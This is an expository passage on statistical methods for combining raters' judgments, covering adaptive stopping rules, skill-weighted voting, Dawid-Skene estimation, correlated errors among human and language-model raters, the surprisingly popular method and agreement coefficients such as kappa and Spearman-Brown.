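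Jain and colleagues also simulated opinion polls for India's 2014 election, in which each of 543 constituencies elected one member of parliament. A pollster can forecast the largest party without knowing who wins every seat. Polling the constituencies in rotation used about 472,000 votes. A procedure that concentrated on the constituencies most likely to settle the national result used about 257,000, and had identified the winner in only 188 seats on average when it stopped.

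### Microsoft's paid raters

Companies that collect millions of judgments care more about the average error over all questions than about a guarantee for each one. Abraham and colleagues designed a stopping rule for this purpose, based on records from Microsoft's internal platform for paid raters. The records contained 250,000 answers from 3,000 workers to 2,700 questions, in 20 types of task. Microsoft used many of the questions to train and evaluate its search engine.

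Margins were spread almost evenly, so no single poll size or required lead would have suited most of the questions. Their rule stops when

lead ≥ C√n − en

where C and e are numbers chosen in advance. The first term reflects the size of the lead that chance alone can produce. The second sets an indifference zone, and it is stated as a gap between the two answers' shares. If e is 0.1, the rule is willing to make more mistakes on questions with 45 to 55% support.

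With C = 2 and e = 0.1, the required lead is 7.5 after 25 votes and rises to 10 after 100. It then falls back to 7.5 after 225 and reaches zero after 400, so voting always stops by then. (The published version rounds fractions up or down at random.) If the count is still close after several hundred votes, the margin is probably small, and the rule accepts whichever answer is ahead.

If e is zero and C is fixed at about 2, the rule is the ordinary significance test, checked after every vote. To prove a guarantee, Abraham and colleagues let C grow slowly with n, as √ln(n²/a). The chance of an error on any question outside the indifference zone is then at most a constant multiple of a. The average number of votes is of order 1/(gap + e)², up to a logarithmic factor, so it stays finite even on a tie. In their experiments, they used a fixed C, tuned to best balance accuracy against the number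 of votes.

They first simulated 100,000 two-answer questions with gaps spread evenly from 0.1 to 0.6. The adaptive rule was more accurate than a fixed-size majority for the same average cost, and it did best when e was between 0.2 and 0.3. These indifference zones are wide; with e at 0.2, the rule treats any support between 40% and 60% as too close to be worth much money. In a 2013 simulation with a simpler rule that lacked the second term, Abraham and colleagues kept the average error below 5% with an average of fewer than eight votes per question. The gaps in that simulation ran from 0.05 to 1, so many of the questions were easy, and the error on the close ones could have been much higher than 5%.

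The rule also saved votes on real answers. One test used 800 questions about whether one sentence follows from another (textual entailment), each with ten votes and a known correct answer. The majority of all ten was wrong about 11% of the time, and the adaptive rule came close to that error with an average of about six votes. No stopping rule could have done much better with these votes, because the remaining errors came from questions on which most of the ten workers were wrong or evenly divided. The rule also beat fixed-size majorities on 500 web pages that workers had sorted into four categories of adult content. These pages had no independent answers, so the researchers counted the majority of about 100 labels per page as correct.

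The Microsoft data also showed where skill matters. The researchers sorted the workers into nine equal-sized groups by error rate, and did the same with the questions. The table shows how many percentage points higher the error rate was in two of the worker groups than among the best workers.

| Questions | Middle group of workers | Worst group of workers |
|---|---|---|
| Easiest ninth | 1 | 4 |
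| Middle ninth | 12 | 36 |
| Hardest ninth | 29 | 50 |

This pattern is partly arithmetic, because on a question that nearly everyone gets right, no large group can be much worse than the rest. "Error" here also means disagreement with the majority, so a worker with unusual but reasonable opinions counts as unskilled. Still, almost any worker will do on an easy question, so knowing who is answering helps mainly on hard ones. The rule has no measure of difficulty beforehand, so the researchers used the length of the poll as a clue. They weighted all workers equally at the start, then gradually raised the weight of good workers and lowered that of bad ones as the poll went on. This worked better than fixed weights.

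### Budget caps and refusal

An anytime-valid rule may never stop on an exact tie, and at 51% support it takes tens of thousands of votes, so anyone who uses one needs to cap the number of votes. The simplest approach is to run the prior-posterior-ratio rule and give no verdict if it hasn't stopped by the cap. This preserves the rule's error guarantee, because withholding a verdict can't add wrong ones. Announcing whichever side is ahead at the cap would void the guarantee.

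A small cap leaves many polls undecided. With a cap of 269 votes and 55% support, the rule would leave about nine polls in ten undecided. The lead rule with a required lead of 15 leaves about one in eleven undecided, but it offers less protection.

BARS, the rule that Liu and colleagues built for repeated answers from an AI model, tries to recognise hopeless cases before the money runs out. The user sets a budget, an error tolerance and a maximum length for an exploratory phase. BARS then proceeds as follows:

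1. After each vote, estimate the gap between the two leading answers and a margin of uncertainty around it.
2. If the gap minus the uncertainty exceeds a set minimum, such as 0.1, treat the question as easy. Continue until a calculated number of consecutive votes agree, then give the majority of all the votes so far.
3. If the exploratory phase ends first, take the lowest plausible gap and use Hoeffding's bound to check whether the remaining budget would be enough.
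4. If it would, spend the whole budget and give the majority answer. If not, refuse.

So the rule can end in an early answer, an answer after the full budget, or a refusal. A refusal means only that this rule couldn't show that this budget was enough. The user can then pay for more votes, ask better-informed raters, or pass the question to an expert.

The rule has a certified mode and a practical mode, and the theorems apply only to the certified one. In that mode, the chance that BARS answers and is wrong is at most the error tolerance plus a small allowance for the chance that the uncertainty estimate fails. With both set to 5%, the limit is 10% of all questions, including those BARS refuses to answer. If BARS answered only a fifth of the questions, half of its answers could be wrong without violating the guarantee.

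Its guarantee against needless refusals is weaker. The chance of refusing a question the budget could have handled is at most the same small allowance plus an error term. This error term has no general upper limit, so the user has to measure it by experiment.

The two modes behaved very differently when Liu and colleagues ran both on simulated questions with ten possible answers, a budget of 1,000 votes and an exploratory phase of up to 250.

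| Gap between the top two answers | Certified mode answers | Average votes, certified | Practical mode answers | Average votes, practical | Wrong among practical answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0% | 250 | 18% | 215 | 31% |
| 0.1 | 0% | 250 | 26% | 212 | 9% |
| 0.2 | 0% | 250 | 73% | 152 | 1% |
| 0.4 | 3% | 275 | 100% | 40 | 0% |
| 0.8 | 100% | 997 | 100% | 14 | 0% |

The certified mode made no mistakes, but it refused nearly all but the easiest questions and used almost the entire budget on those. One cause is a worst-case calculation of how many consecutive votes must agree. Replacing it with a calculation based on the observed shares cut the average at a gap of 0.8 from 997 votes to 90, still without an error. The other cause is a very loose uncertainty estimate. At a gap of 0.2, the certified mode would need about 21,800 votes just to classify a question as easy, while the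 prior-posterior-ratio rule could identify the leading answer in the same simulated population after about 300. That rule has to show only that the gap is above zero, not above 0.1, but this explains only part of the difference. Liu and colleagues put tighter confidence sequences first on their list of improvements.

The practical mode replaces the loose estimate with two standard deviations, recalculated after every vote. This is the repeated significance test with a minimum gap and an exploratory limit added to restrain it. These restraints work well when the gap is large. At a gap of 0.05, the practical mode leaves most questions unanswered, and nearly a third of the answers it gives are wrong. In another simulation, with a gap of 0.2 and a budget of 500, it left 43% of the questions unanswered even though the budget was sufficient.

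Refusing to answer some questions can lose correct answers, even when the remaining answers look more accurate. Liu and colleagues gave a small language model 80 school mathematics problems, with up to 16 attempts at each. BARS in its practical mode answered 65 of them and was right on 94% of those, while the majority answer from all 16 attempts was right on 89% of all 80. With so few problems, that difference could be chance. The majority answer would have been right on 10 of the 15 problems that BARS refused.

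## Unequal skill and shared mistakes among raters

The moderator can count every user's vote equally because the question is what most users think. When a claim has a correct answer, some raters are more likely than others to get it right, and counting votes equally ignores that difference. Raters may also make the same mistakes, in which case each extra vote adds less information than an independent vote would.

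### The weight of a vote

Suppose a newspaper editor asks three colleagues whether a photograph is genuine. One, a picture specialist, is right 90% of the time, and the other two are each right 70% of the time. They make their mistakes independently, and each is as accurate on fake photographs as on genuine ones. The specialist says this photograph is fake, and the other two say it is genuine.

If the photograph is fake, the chance of these three votes is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.081. If it is genuine, the chance is 0.1 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.049. An editor who thought both equally likely beforehand should now put the chance of a fake at 62%, because the specialist's vote outweighs the other two combined.

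In general, a vote from a rater with accuracy q multiplies the odds in favour of that rater's answer by q/(1 − q). The specialist's vote multiplies them by 9. Each of the other votes multiplies them by 2.33, which makes 5.4 for the pair. Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition, so the most accurate rule gives each vote the weight

ln(q/(1 − q))

and picks the answer with the larger total. If one answer was more likely beforehand, the logarithm of its prior odds goes into the total too.

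| Rater's accuracy | Weight of the vote |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 0.41 |
| 70% | 0.85 |
| 80% | 1.39 |
| 90% | 2.20 |
| 99% | 4.60 |

A rater who guesses gets no weight, and one who is usually wrong gets a negative weight, so their vote counts towards the opposite answer. Gao, Lu and Zhou point out in *Exact Exponent in Optimal Rates for Crowdsourcing* (2016) that a rater who is usually wrong is still informative. If all raters have the same accuracy above one half, as in Condorcet's theorem, the weights are equal and the best rule is a simple majority.

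With the editor's three colleagues, the weighted rule always gives the specialist's answer, so it is right 90% of the time. A simple majority is right only 86.8% of the time, so the editor would do better to ask the specialist alone than to take a majority vote of all three. With two more colleagues at 70%, a simple majority of the five is right 89.0% of the time and the weighted rule 91.7%. The weaker raters are useful even when they can't change the verdict, because their answers show how far to trust it. The specialist is right 98% of the time when the two others agree and 62% of the time when both disagree.

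Many raters are better at recognising one answer than the other, so how much a rater's vote should count depends on which answer they give. Passonneau and Carpenter, in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (2014), work through a case with two categories, where the first applies to only 20% of items. Two raters choose the first category and one chooses the second. The two votes for the first category are 1.9 and 2.2 times as likely if it is correct as if it is not, but the vote for the second is 8 times as likely if that one is correct. Together, the three votes are about twice as likely if the second category is correct. The second category is also four times as common, so the majority has only an 11% chance of being right.

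### Estimating skill

The simplest way to estimate skill is to test raters on questions with known answers, but precise estimates require long tests. A rater who gets 80 out of 100 right probably has an accuracy between 72 and 88%, so the proper weight is anywhere from 0.9 to 2.0. A short test can even produce an infinite weight. A perfect score on ten questions gives an estimated accuracy of 100%, and the rater's vote would then overrule everyone else's. One remedy is to add an imaginary right answer and an imaginary wrong one to each record, which turns ten out of ten into eleven out of twelve and gives a weight of 2.4.

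Without known answers, the only evidence of skill is how often raters agree. Over a long series of photographs, the specialist will agree with each of the other two raters 66% of the time, and those two will agree with each other 58% of the time. If all three are better than chance, these figures are possible only if the specialist is right 90% of the time and the other two are each right 70% of the time.

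In 1979 Dawid and Skene published a method that uses such patterns, originally to reconcile the patient histories that several doctors had taken. It alternates between estimating the raters' skill and estimating the answers:

1. Start with a provisional answer to each claim, usually the majority's.
2. Treat the provisional answers as correct and use them to estimate each rater's accuracy.
3. Weight the votes by these accuracies and calculate a new probability for each answer.
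4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, with the probabilities in place of definite answers, until the estimates settle.

Suppose the editor's colleagues judge a very large number of photographs, half of them fake. Comparing each rater's verdicts with the majority's gives an estimated accuracy of 87% for the specialist and 79% for each of the others. These figures are too close together because the two weaker raters sometimes outvote the specialist when the specialist is right. With these estimates, the two still prevail when they both disagree with the specialist, but the probability that they are right is only 68%. The next estimates of accuracy take this doubt into account. By the seventh round, the estimates are 87% and 71%, and the specialist's verdict prevails on the disputed photographs. Further rounds bring the estimates close to 90% and 70%.

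The full method estimates how common each answer is and how accurate each rater is when that answer is correct. It has to assume that most raters are better than chance, because the colleagues' votes would look the same if their accuracies were 10%, 30% and 30% and every correct answer were reversed. Passonneau and Carpenter warn that the method can't distinguish truth from lies if too many raters deliberately give wrong answers.

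The method can't measure raters' skill from a single claim. Suppose five strangers vote three to two for yes. Starting from the majority's answer, the method would give the three yes voters perfect scores and the other two zero, and the next round would confirm yes. Starting from no would confirm no in the same way. The votes can't show both which answer is right and who is good at finding it, so evidence of skill has to come from other claims that require the same kind of skill.

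Even a large collection of claims may contain few judgments from each rater. *Comparing Bayesian Models of Annotation* (Paun, Carpenter and colleagues, 2018) used data from an online game in which half of the 294 players had judged 13 items or fewer. With so few judgments, a rater can easily seem skilled by luck. The paper compared six statistical models on four datasets and found that models allowing for differences between raters generally did better, but those with a separate estimate for each rater can fit the noise. A compromise is to pull each estimate towards the average of all raters, most strongly for raters with few judgments.

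### What a simple majority loses

Gao and colleagues calculated how fast the error falls as the number of raters grows, for the best possible rule and for a simple majority. With n raters, the error of the best rule shrinks roughly like exp(−nI), where I is the average over raters of

−ln(2√(q(1 − q)))

For equally skilled raters, this rate equals the one Liao and colleagues found for simple majorities. When skill varies, a simple majority has a lower rate, J, which is the negative of the smallest value that the average of ln(qt + (1 − q)/t) over raters takes for t between 0 and 1. The ratio I/J is how many times as many raters a simple majority needs when the error tolerance is very strict.

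| Mix of raters | Extra raters a simple majority needs |
|---|---|
| All at the same accuracy | none |
| One third at 90%, two thirds at 70% | 28% |
| Half at 90%, half at 60% | 58% |
| Half at 90%, half guessing | 129% |

So knowing who is skilled saves few judgments if the raters are similar in skill, but can halve the number needed if many of them are guessing. The figures assume the weights are exactly right. Gao and colleagues show that estimated weights can achieve the same rate if the estimates are accurate enough, which requires many claims. In the formula for I, skill matters on every claim, whereas Abraham and colleagues found on Microsoft's platform that it hardly matters on easy questions.

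### Choosing the next rater

If the editor knows each colleague's strengths, the editor can use the votes so far to decide whom to ask next. Suppose the evidence favours "genuine" by four to one and there is time for one more opinion. Anna recognises 90% of genuine photographs but only 60% of fakes, while Ben recognises 60% of genuine photographs and 90% of fakes. A vote of "fake" from Anna multiplies the odds of a fake by six and changes the verdict, while the same vote from Ben multiplies the odds by only 2.25 and leaves the verdict unchanged. Asking Anna therefore lowers the chance of error from 20% to 16%, while asking Ben doesn't lower it. If the evidence favoured "fake" by four to one, the editor should ask Ben.

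*Optimal Stopping and Worker Selection in Crowdsourcing* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2017) extends Wald's test to include this choice. Its method, Ada-SPRT, minimises the chance of a wrong verdict plus a fixed cost per vote. If a vote costs as much as one percentage point in the chance of a wrong verdict, Anna's is worth buying. The method plans several votes ahead, because a vote may be useless on its own but valuable combined with a later one. It starts from the maximum number of votes allowed and works backwards, calculating for each possible state of the evidence whether to stop and, if not, whom to ask.

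In Ada-SPRT, the evidence needed for a verdict never rises as the number of votes nears the maximum, because fewer chances remain to use another vote. But the lead required by the prior-posterior-ratio rule grows during the poll. That rule must work for every possible margin, while Ada-SPRT assumes that the editor already knows how accurate the raters are and what share of the photographs are genuine. Li and colleagues estimate that share from the whole collection and note that it cannot be estimated from a single item.

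The raters' skill may be unknown at first. *Optimizing Resources for On-the-Fly Label Estimation with Multiple Unknown Medical Experts* (Bary, Godelaine and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for clinics where cases arrive one at a time. Each case goes first to the two most trusted experts. The method weights their answers by estimated accuracy and adds experts until confidence in one answer reaches a set level. After each case, it re-estimates everyone's accuracy using alternating steps like those of Dawid and Skene. It uses many experts at the start, when little is known about them, and fewer later.

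On a dataset of tweets about the weather, rated by Mechanical Turk workers, this method needed an average of six raters per item to reach 88% accuracy. A version that asked the same number of raters about every item needed twelve. Both versions weighted votes by estimated skill, so the saving came from stopping early on easy tweets and doesn't show how much the weighting helps. None of the three datasets contained judgments by doctors; the only medical one used six neural networks in place of experts.

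### Copied votes and popular errors

Raters' skill weights can be added together only if the raters make their mistakes independently. Two colleagues who always give the same answer should together get the weight of one rater, no matter how many photographs they judge.

Seeing earlier votes can make raters repeat each other's mistakes. Suppose raters vote in turn, each with private evidence that is right 70% of the time, and each sensibly combines it with the votes already cast. If the first two agree, the third should join them even against their own evidence, because two votes outweigh one piece of evidence. The third vote therefore tells the fourth rater nothing new, so the fourth and everyone after should also join the first two. If the first two disagree, their votes cancel, and the next two raters are in the same position as the first two were.

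The result is as reliable as a lead rule with a required lead of 2, which is wrong 15.5% of the time at this accuracy. A thousand raters may then vote almost unanimously for the wrong answer. *Selected Topics of Social Physics* (2023) describes such imitation as a cause of "herding". Blind voting prevents imitation, but it does not help if the editor recruits everyone from a single course that taught a wrong rule for spotting fakes. Recruiting from several courses might help in that case.

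Votes can also be perfectly independent while most raters are wrong, as they were about the official language of Mozambique. Only new information, such as a map, an expert or a different question, will help in that case, not blind voting or more votes.

### The effective number of votes

Aksu (2026), in *Odds Law*, models shared mistakes with a hidden factor that raises or lowers all raters' accuracy together. The factor might be a common training course, or the difficulty of the claim itself. Once it is fixed, the votes are independent. Let c be the correlation between two raters' mistakes across many claims. The variance of the share of correct votes is then

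(q(1 − q)/n) × (1 + (n − 1)c)

where q is the average accuracy. Without correlation the variance would be q(1 − q)/n, so n correlated votes vary as much as

n/(1 + (n − 1)c)

independent ones. This is the effective number of votes. With a correlation of 0.1, 10 votes are worth 5.3, 100 are worth 9.2 and 1,000 are worth 9.9. The effective number can never exceed 1/c, here 10.

Large polls can be accurate even when the effective number is low. If accuracy varied between 60% and 80% from claim to claim, the votes would be correlated, but the majority of a large enough crowd would still be right every time. Aksu shows that the error rate of an infinitely large crowd equals the chance that accuracy on a claim falls below one half. This is the error floor, and extra votes can't lower it.

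Suppose accuracy averages 70% and varies across claims according to a Beta(7,3) distribution, a bell-like curve between 0 and 1. Accuracy is then below one half on 9% of claims, and most raters get those claims wrong. The 9% equals the chance of at least seven heads in nine tosses of a fair coin, which is (36 + 9 + 1)/512 = 46/512. The correlation between raters' errors is 1/11, so the effective number of votes can't exceed 11.

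| Votes per claim | Wrong majorities if accuracy is always 70% | Wrong majorities if accuracy follows Beta(7,3) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 5 | 16% | 20% |
| 11 | 8% | 16% |
| 101 | under 0.01% | 9.9% |
| Unlimited | 0% | 9.0% |

Eleven independent votes would have an error rate of 7.8%, slightly below the 9.0% floor. The effective number measures how much the vote share varies and is only a rough guide to the error rate.

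The wrong majorities are mostly narrow ones. If true and false claims are equally common, a 70% majority in an unlimited crowd could mean that the claim is one on which 70% of people are right, or one on which only 30% are. The Beta(7,3) distribution makes the first possibility (7/3)⁴, or 30, times as likely. The same calculation gives the reliability of other majorities:

| Share of an unlimited crowd behind the majority answer | Chance that the answer is right |
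|---|---|
| 55% | 69% |
| 60% | 84% |
| 70% | 97% |
| 90% | 99.98% |

These figures depend on the assumed distribution, which one could check only by using similar claims with known answers. Such a floor may also help explain why adding fact-checkers to a crowd eventually stops improving its accuracy.

The moderator can still count all 1,000 blind votes from randomly drawn users as evidence of what users think, but they may be worth only about ten votes as evidence of a fact.

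### The surprisingly popular answer

When most raters may be wrong, the editor can also ask each rater to predict what percentage of the others will say yes, and then choose the answer whose actual share is higher than its average predicted share. Prelec and colleagues call this the surprisingly popular answer.

Their explanation uses two possible worlds. In the actual one, Philadelphia is not the capital of Pennsylvania and 60% of people say that it is. In the other, it is the capital and 90% say so. The majority says yes in both worlds, so a majority vote doesn't show which one is actual. People know these percentages but not which world they live in, so they predict that between 60 and 90% will say yes. The actual share is 60%, lower than the average prediction, so "no" is the surprisingly popular answer.

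If both worlds are equally likely at first, someone inclined to say yes should put the chance of the second world at 60% and predict 78% yes votes. Someone inclined to say no should put it at 20% and predict 66%. The average prediction in the actual world is then 73%. With these predictions, the method returns yes only if more than 75% of raters say yes, instead of the more than 50% needed for a simple majority. About 30 ideal raters would reduce the error to 5%, while a simple majority would become more likely to give the wrong answer as more raters voted.

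Weighting votes by confidence can't replace the predictions. Prelec and colleagues construct two questions with opposite correct answers on which ideal raters would cast the same votes with the same confidence. On the real Philadelphia question, people who said yes were about as confident as those who said no.

The proof for two answers makes strong assumptions:

- raters' evidence is independent once the correct answer is fixed
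- all raters start from the same prior probabilities and know how votes would divide in each world
- they reason correctly and answer honestly
- there are enough raters for chance to play no part

Raters who can't predict the vote and write down 50% do little harm, because they only push the result towards the majority's answer. A rater who wants a particular answer to win can cheat by predicting few votes for it. Prelec and colleagues suggest discouraging this with payments that reward accurate predictions and honest answers.

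They tested the method on state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks. It made 48% fewer errors than majority voting on state capitals but only 14% fewer on general knowledge, where most predictions were close to an even split and could seldom overturn a majority. For the artworks, it lowered the share of votes needed to judge a work expensive from 50% to about 25%, which corrected the professionals' excessive caution. On the 290 items for which they also asked about confidence, it made 24% fewer errors than confidence-weighted voting.

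These questions were unusually favourable to the method. The ones about capitals all named the state's largest city, which people often assume is the capital. The researchers used pilot surveys to choose the 80 general knowledge questions, and the majority had been wrong on 39 of them. A method that can overturn majorities can improve accuracy much less on questions where the majority is usually right.

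In *Does the "surprisingly popular" method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?*, Rutchick, Ross and colleagues (2020) tested the method on future events and registered their analysis plans in advance.

| Events and raters | Majority right | Surprisingly popular answer right |
|---|---|---|
| 216 American football games, all students | 53.9% | 51.4% |
| The same games, best fifth on a football quiz | 59.0% | 60.2% |
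| 110 US election races, all participants | 79.1% | 80.0% |
| The same races, perfect scorers on a politics quiz | 79.6% | 82.7% |
| 465 basketball games, mainly fans | 65.9% | 67.3% |

The advantage among knowledgeable raters is consistent but tiny, at 2.5 football games, 3.5 election races and 6.5 basketball games. Among people who only rated themselves extremely knowledgeable about politics, the method scored 71.8%, worse than the majority's 77.3%. Rutchick and colleagues call their findings inconclusive. Future events are also a hard test, because raters may have no evidence that favors one outcome over the other.

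With three or more answers, more than one can be more popular than predicted. Prelec and colleagues extend the method to this case by assuming that people who vote for an answer think it more probable than other voters do. *The Wisdom of the Crowd and Higher-Order Beliefs* (2021) gives a three-answer example in which both the simple and the extended method pick a wrong answer. According to *Identifying Wisdom (of the Crowd)* (2021), Prelec and McCoy later generalised the approach to any number of answers.

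A moderator who wants to know what most users think shouldn't use the surprisingly popular method. If 55% of users find a comment offensive but users predicted, on average, that 70% would, the method's answer is "not offensive", even though most users find the comment offensive.

### Panels of language models

Language models are much cheaper than human raters, and a panel of different models may look like a jury. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Newer models may share fewer mistakes than these older ones.

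In two of the datasets, MNLI and SNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, it is to choose which of two hypotheses better explains some events. Each item in these three datasets had labels from 100 people, and Kohli treated the most common label as correct. In RewardBench, which has its own answer key, the task is to choose the better of two AI responses. Kohli used 1,000 items from each of the four datasets.

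| Dataset | Best single model | Majority of nine | Predicted majority if mistakes were independent | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 71.8% | 72.0% | 94.0% | 2.2 |
| SNLI | 84.2% | 77.7% | 91.7% | 2.4 |
| AlphaNLI | 91.2% | 88.7% | 96.3% | 2.5 |
| RewardBench | 95.5% | 92.7% | 99.5% | 2.0 |

On MNLI, the average correlation between the mistakes of two models in a panel of nine was 0.39. With that correlation, a panel of unlimited size would be equivalent to at most 2.6 independent votes. All nine models were wrong together on 51 items, whereas independent mistakes would have produced less than one such item. The panel's unanimous answers were wrong 9% of the time. Choosing models from different companies hardly helped, with a correlation of 0.39 compared with 0.44 for models from the same company. Asking the models to reason step by step before answering raised the average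 correlation to 0.46.

Kohli estimates that ten human labels are worth 5.8 effective votes on MNLI, 4.8 on SNLI and 4.0 on AlphaNLI, roughly twice as many as the nine models. By the formula, unlimited human raters would be worth about 12, 8 and 6 votes, compared with about 3 for unlimited models on each dataset. Ten human labels count for fewer than ten votes entirely because people disagree more about some items than others. Copying can't explain the shortfall, because Kohli drew the labels independently from the 100 answers to each item.

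For the models, Kohli tried to separate difficulty from other shared causes by grouping items by how much people disagreed about them. With ten groups, difficulty explained only 13.5% of the gap between actual and predicted accuracy on MNLI. Human disagreement is an imperfect measure of what is difficult for models, so the true contribution may be larger. Whether difficulty or another shared cause explains more of the gap, adding more models of the same kind would be futile.

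Two methods of weighting models by skill closed at most 11% of the gap across all four datasets. On MNLI, weighting each model by its accuracy on items with known answers raised the result from 72.0 to 72.2%. The Dawid-Skene method lowered it to 70.7%, because it estimates skill from agreement, and models that make the same mistakes agree with one another.

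## Reliability of a dataset and certainty about one claim

Researchers who collect judgments on many claims usually report one figure for how well the raters agreed across the whole set. That figure can be very high even if the verdict on one of the claims is little better than a coin toss.

### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose two raters each judge the same 100 comments for the moderator, with these results:

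| | Second rater: offensive | Second rater: not offensive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First rater: offensive | 40 | 9 | 49 |
| First rater: not offensive | 6 | 45 | 51 |
| Total | 46 | 54 | 100 |

The raters agree on 85 comments, but they would agree on many even if their answers had nothing to do with each other. Both would then say "offensive" about 0.49 × 0.46 = 23% of the time and "not offensive" about 0.51 × 0.54 = 28% of the time, which makes 50% after rounding. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, measures how much of the remaining room for agreement the raters filled:

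kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement)

Here kappa is (0.85 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.70. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means as much agreement as chance would produce, and a negative value means less than chance would produce.

The counts come from *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* (Shankar and Bangdiwala, 2014), which compares them with a set in which one answer is rare. In that set, both raters say yes to 80 items and no to 5, and they disagree on 15. Raw agreement is again 85%, but chance agreement is now 78% because both raters say yes so often, and kappa drops to 0.32. In another of the paper's examples, the raters agree on 90 of 100 items, but kappa is −0.05.

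Kappa can fall in this way even if the raters are just as skilled as before. Suppose two raters are each right about 95% of offensive comments and 95% of harmless ones, and make their mistakes independently:

| Share of comments that are offensive | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90.5% | 0.81 |
| 5% | 90.5% | 0.45 |
| 1% | 90.5% | 0.14 |

This is a flaw if the moderator wants to measure the raters' skill, because the raters in the last row are as good as those in the first. But a low kappa is useful if the moderator wants to know how far to trust the "offensive" labels. When only 1% of comments are offensive, only about one in six of the comments a rater calls offensive really is.

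In the extreme case, where one rater gives every item the same answer, observed agreement equals chance agreement whatever the other rater does, so kappa is zero. This happened in parts of *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), an analysis of social media comments about harms from AI, although the two raters mostly agreed. The paper therefore also reports raw agreement and Gwet's AC1, a coefficient that calculates chance agreement differently. For Shankar and Bangdiwala's set with 85% agreement and few "no" answers, AC1 is 0.81 and kappa is 0.32. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) describes a long dispute over replacing kappa with coefficients like AC1, and cites Vach and Gerke's objection that AC1 rests on a different model and so does not simply repair kappa. A reader can't compare an AC1 from one dataset with a kappa from another.

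Two other coefficients are common, and *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026) explains when each is suitable. Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. Unlike Cohen's kappa, it allows any number of raters and missing answers, and it can treat ratings that are close together on a scale as a smaller disagreement than ratings that are far apart. For both sets with 85% agreement, alpha equals kappa to two decimal places.

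The intraclass correlation is used mainly for numerical ratings. It is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between items rather than from differences between raters or random noise. For yes-or-no votes by randomly drawn raters, it equals the variance of p across claims divided by the variance of a single vote on a randomly chosen claim.

### Averages of several ratings

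A coefficient for single ratings understates the reliability of a dataset that publishes the average of several. Suppose single ratings have a variance of 1 and an intraclass correlation of R. Differences between items then account for R of the variance, and noise accounts for 1 − R. Averaging k independent ratings leaves the first part unchanged and divides the noise by k. The reliability of the average is therefore R/(R + (1 − R)/k), which is the same as

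Rₖ = kR/(1 + (k − 1)R)

This is the Spearman-Brown formula, which Charles Spearman and William Brown published separately in 1910. Rₖ is also the correlation to expect between these averages and those of another k raters who judge the same items. Solving for k gives the number of ratings needed for a chosen reliability:

k = Rₖ(1 − R)/(R(1 − Rₖ))

Wong and Paritosh (2022), in *k-Rater Reliability*, tested how much averaging ratings improves reliability. They used WordSim-353, a set of 353 word pairs whose similarity 13 people had each rated from 1 to 10. They collected two new sets of 13 ratings per pair on Mechanical Turk and compared them. The reliability was 0.574 for single ratings and 0.940 for averages of 13, close to the 0.946 that the Spearman-Brown formula predicts. Even when they estimated the reliability of single ratings from only two ratings per pair, the formula closely predicted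 the reliability of averages of every size up to 13.

The formula applies to averages, including the share of yes votes, but not to the majority verdict. Wong and Paritosh knew of no equivalent formula for majority verdicts and listed finding one as an open problem.

In *PainterBench*, Dalumura Hettige and Oppenlaender (2026) used the formula to decide how many raters to hire. They wanted people to rate the creativity of 3,000 drawings, most of them by AI models, and required a reliability of at least 0.75. For that target, the formula becomes k = 3(1 − R)/R. In a pilot with 30 drawings, R was 0.33, which would require 7 raters per drawing. But 30 drawings give only a rough estimate, so they used the lower end of the confidence interval for R, 0.21, which requires 12.

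The caution was justified, because the average of seven ratings would have had a reliability of only 0.70 in the full study. The average of 12 ratings had a reliability of 0.80, which corresponds to an R of about 0.25.

High reliability doesn't show that the ratings are correct, because raters may share the same mistakes.

### A close claim in a reliable set

Suppose the moderator has 100 comments. On 50 of them, 98% of users would say "offensive", and on 49 of them only 2% would. On the last one, users would split 52 to 48.

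Two randomly drawn users would agree on 95.6% of these comments on average. Kappa and the intraclass correlation are both 0.91, which counts as "almost perfect" on a widely used scale that Landis and Koch published in 1977. If five users judge each comment, the Spearman-Brown formula gives the share of yes votes a reliability of 0.98. Yet the majority of five is nearly useless on the last comment:

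| | Each clear comment | The split comment | Average over the set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a majority of five is wrong | 0.008% | 46% | 0.5% |
| Chance that two separate polls of five give the same verdict | 99.98% | 50% | 99.5% |

Replacing the split comment with another clear one would raise the intraclass correlation only from 0.91 to 0.92, so nobody could tell from the coefficient that the set contained a split comment. Keeping the error within 5% takes one vote on each clear comment and about 1,690 on the split one.

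The counts for individual comments are more informative. The split comment produces a three-to-two vote 62% of the time, while each clear comment does so only 0.4% of the time. A three-to-two vote in this set therefore probably belongs to the split comment and is a good reason for the moderator to ask more users. But this check misses the split comment 38% of the time, when its vote is four-to-one or unanimous.

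A set can also have a reliability of zero even when each verdict is fairly certain. Suppose 70% of users would call each of the 100 comments offensive. Two users would agree 58% of the time, exactly as often as expected by chance, so kappa is zero. The intraclass correlation is also zero, and by the Spearman-Brown formula it stays at zero however many ratings the moderator averages. But a majority of 17 users would give the right verdict on each comment 96% of the time. Agreement coefficients depend on how well the ratings distinguish one item from another, and here the same share of users would call each comment offensive.

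### Dividing a budget between items and raters

Researchers who evaluate AI systems differ widely on how many raters to use, with published answers ranging from one per item to more than a hundred. They usually want to know which of two systems better matches human judgments. With a fixed budget, they can either have more items rated or collect more ratings per item.

Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, studied this choice by simulation. For each item, their program draws a set of probabilities for the possible answers from distributions fitted to real ratings. Simulated human raters and system A answer according to these probabilities. System B answers according to the same probabilities mixed with random noise, so A is better by design. Each item receives K human ratings and K answers from each system.

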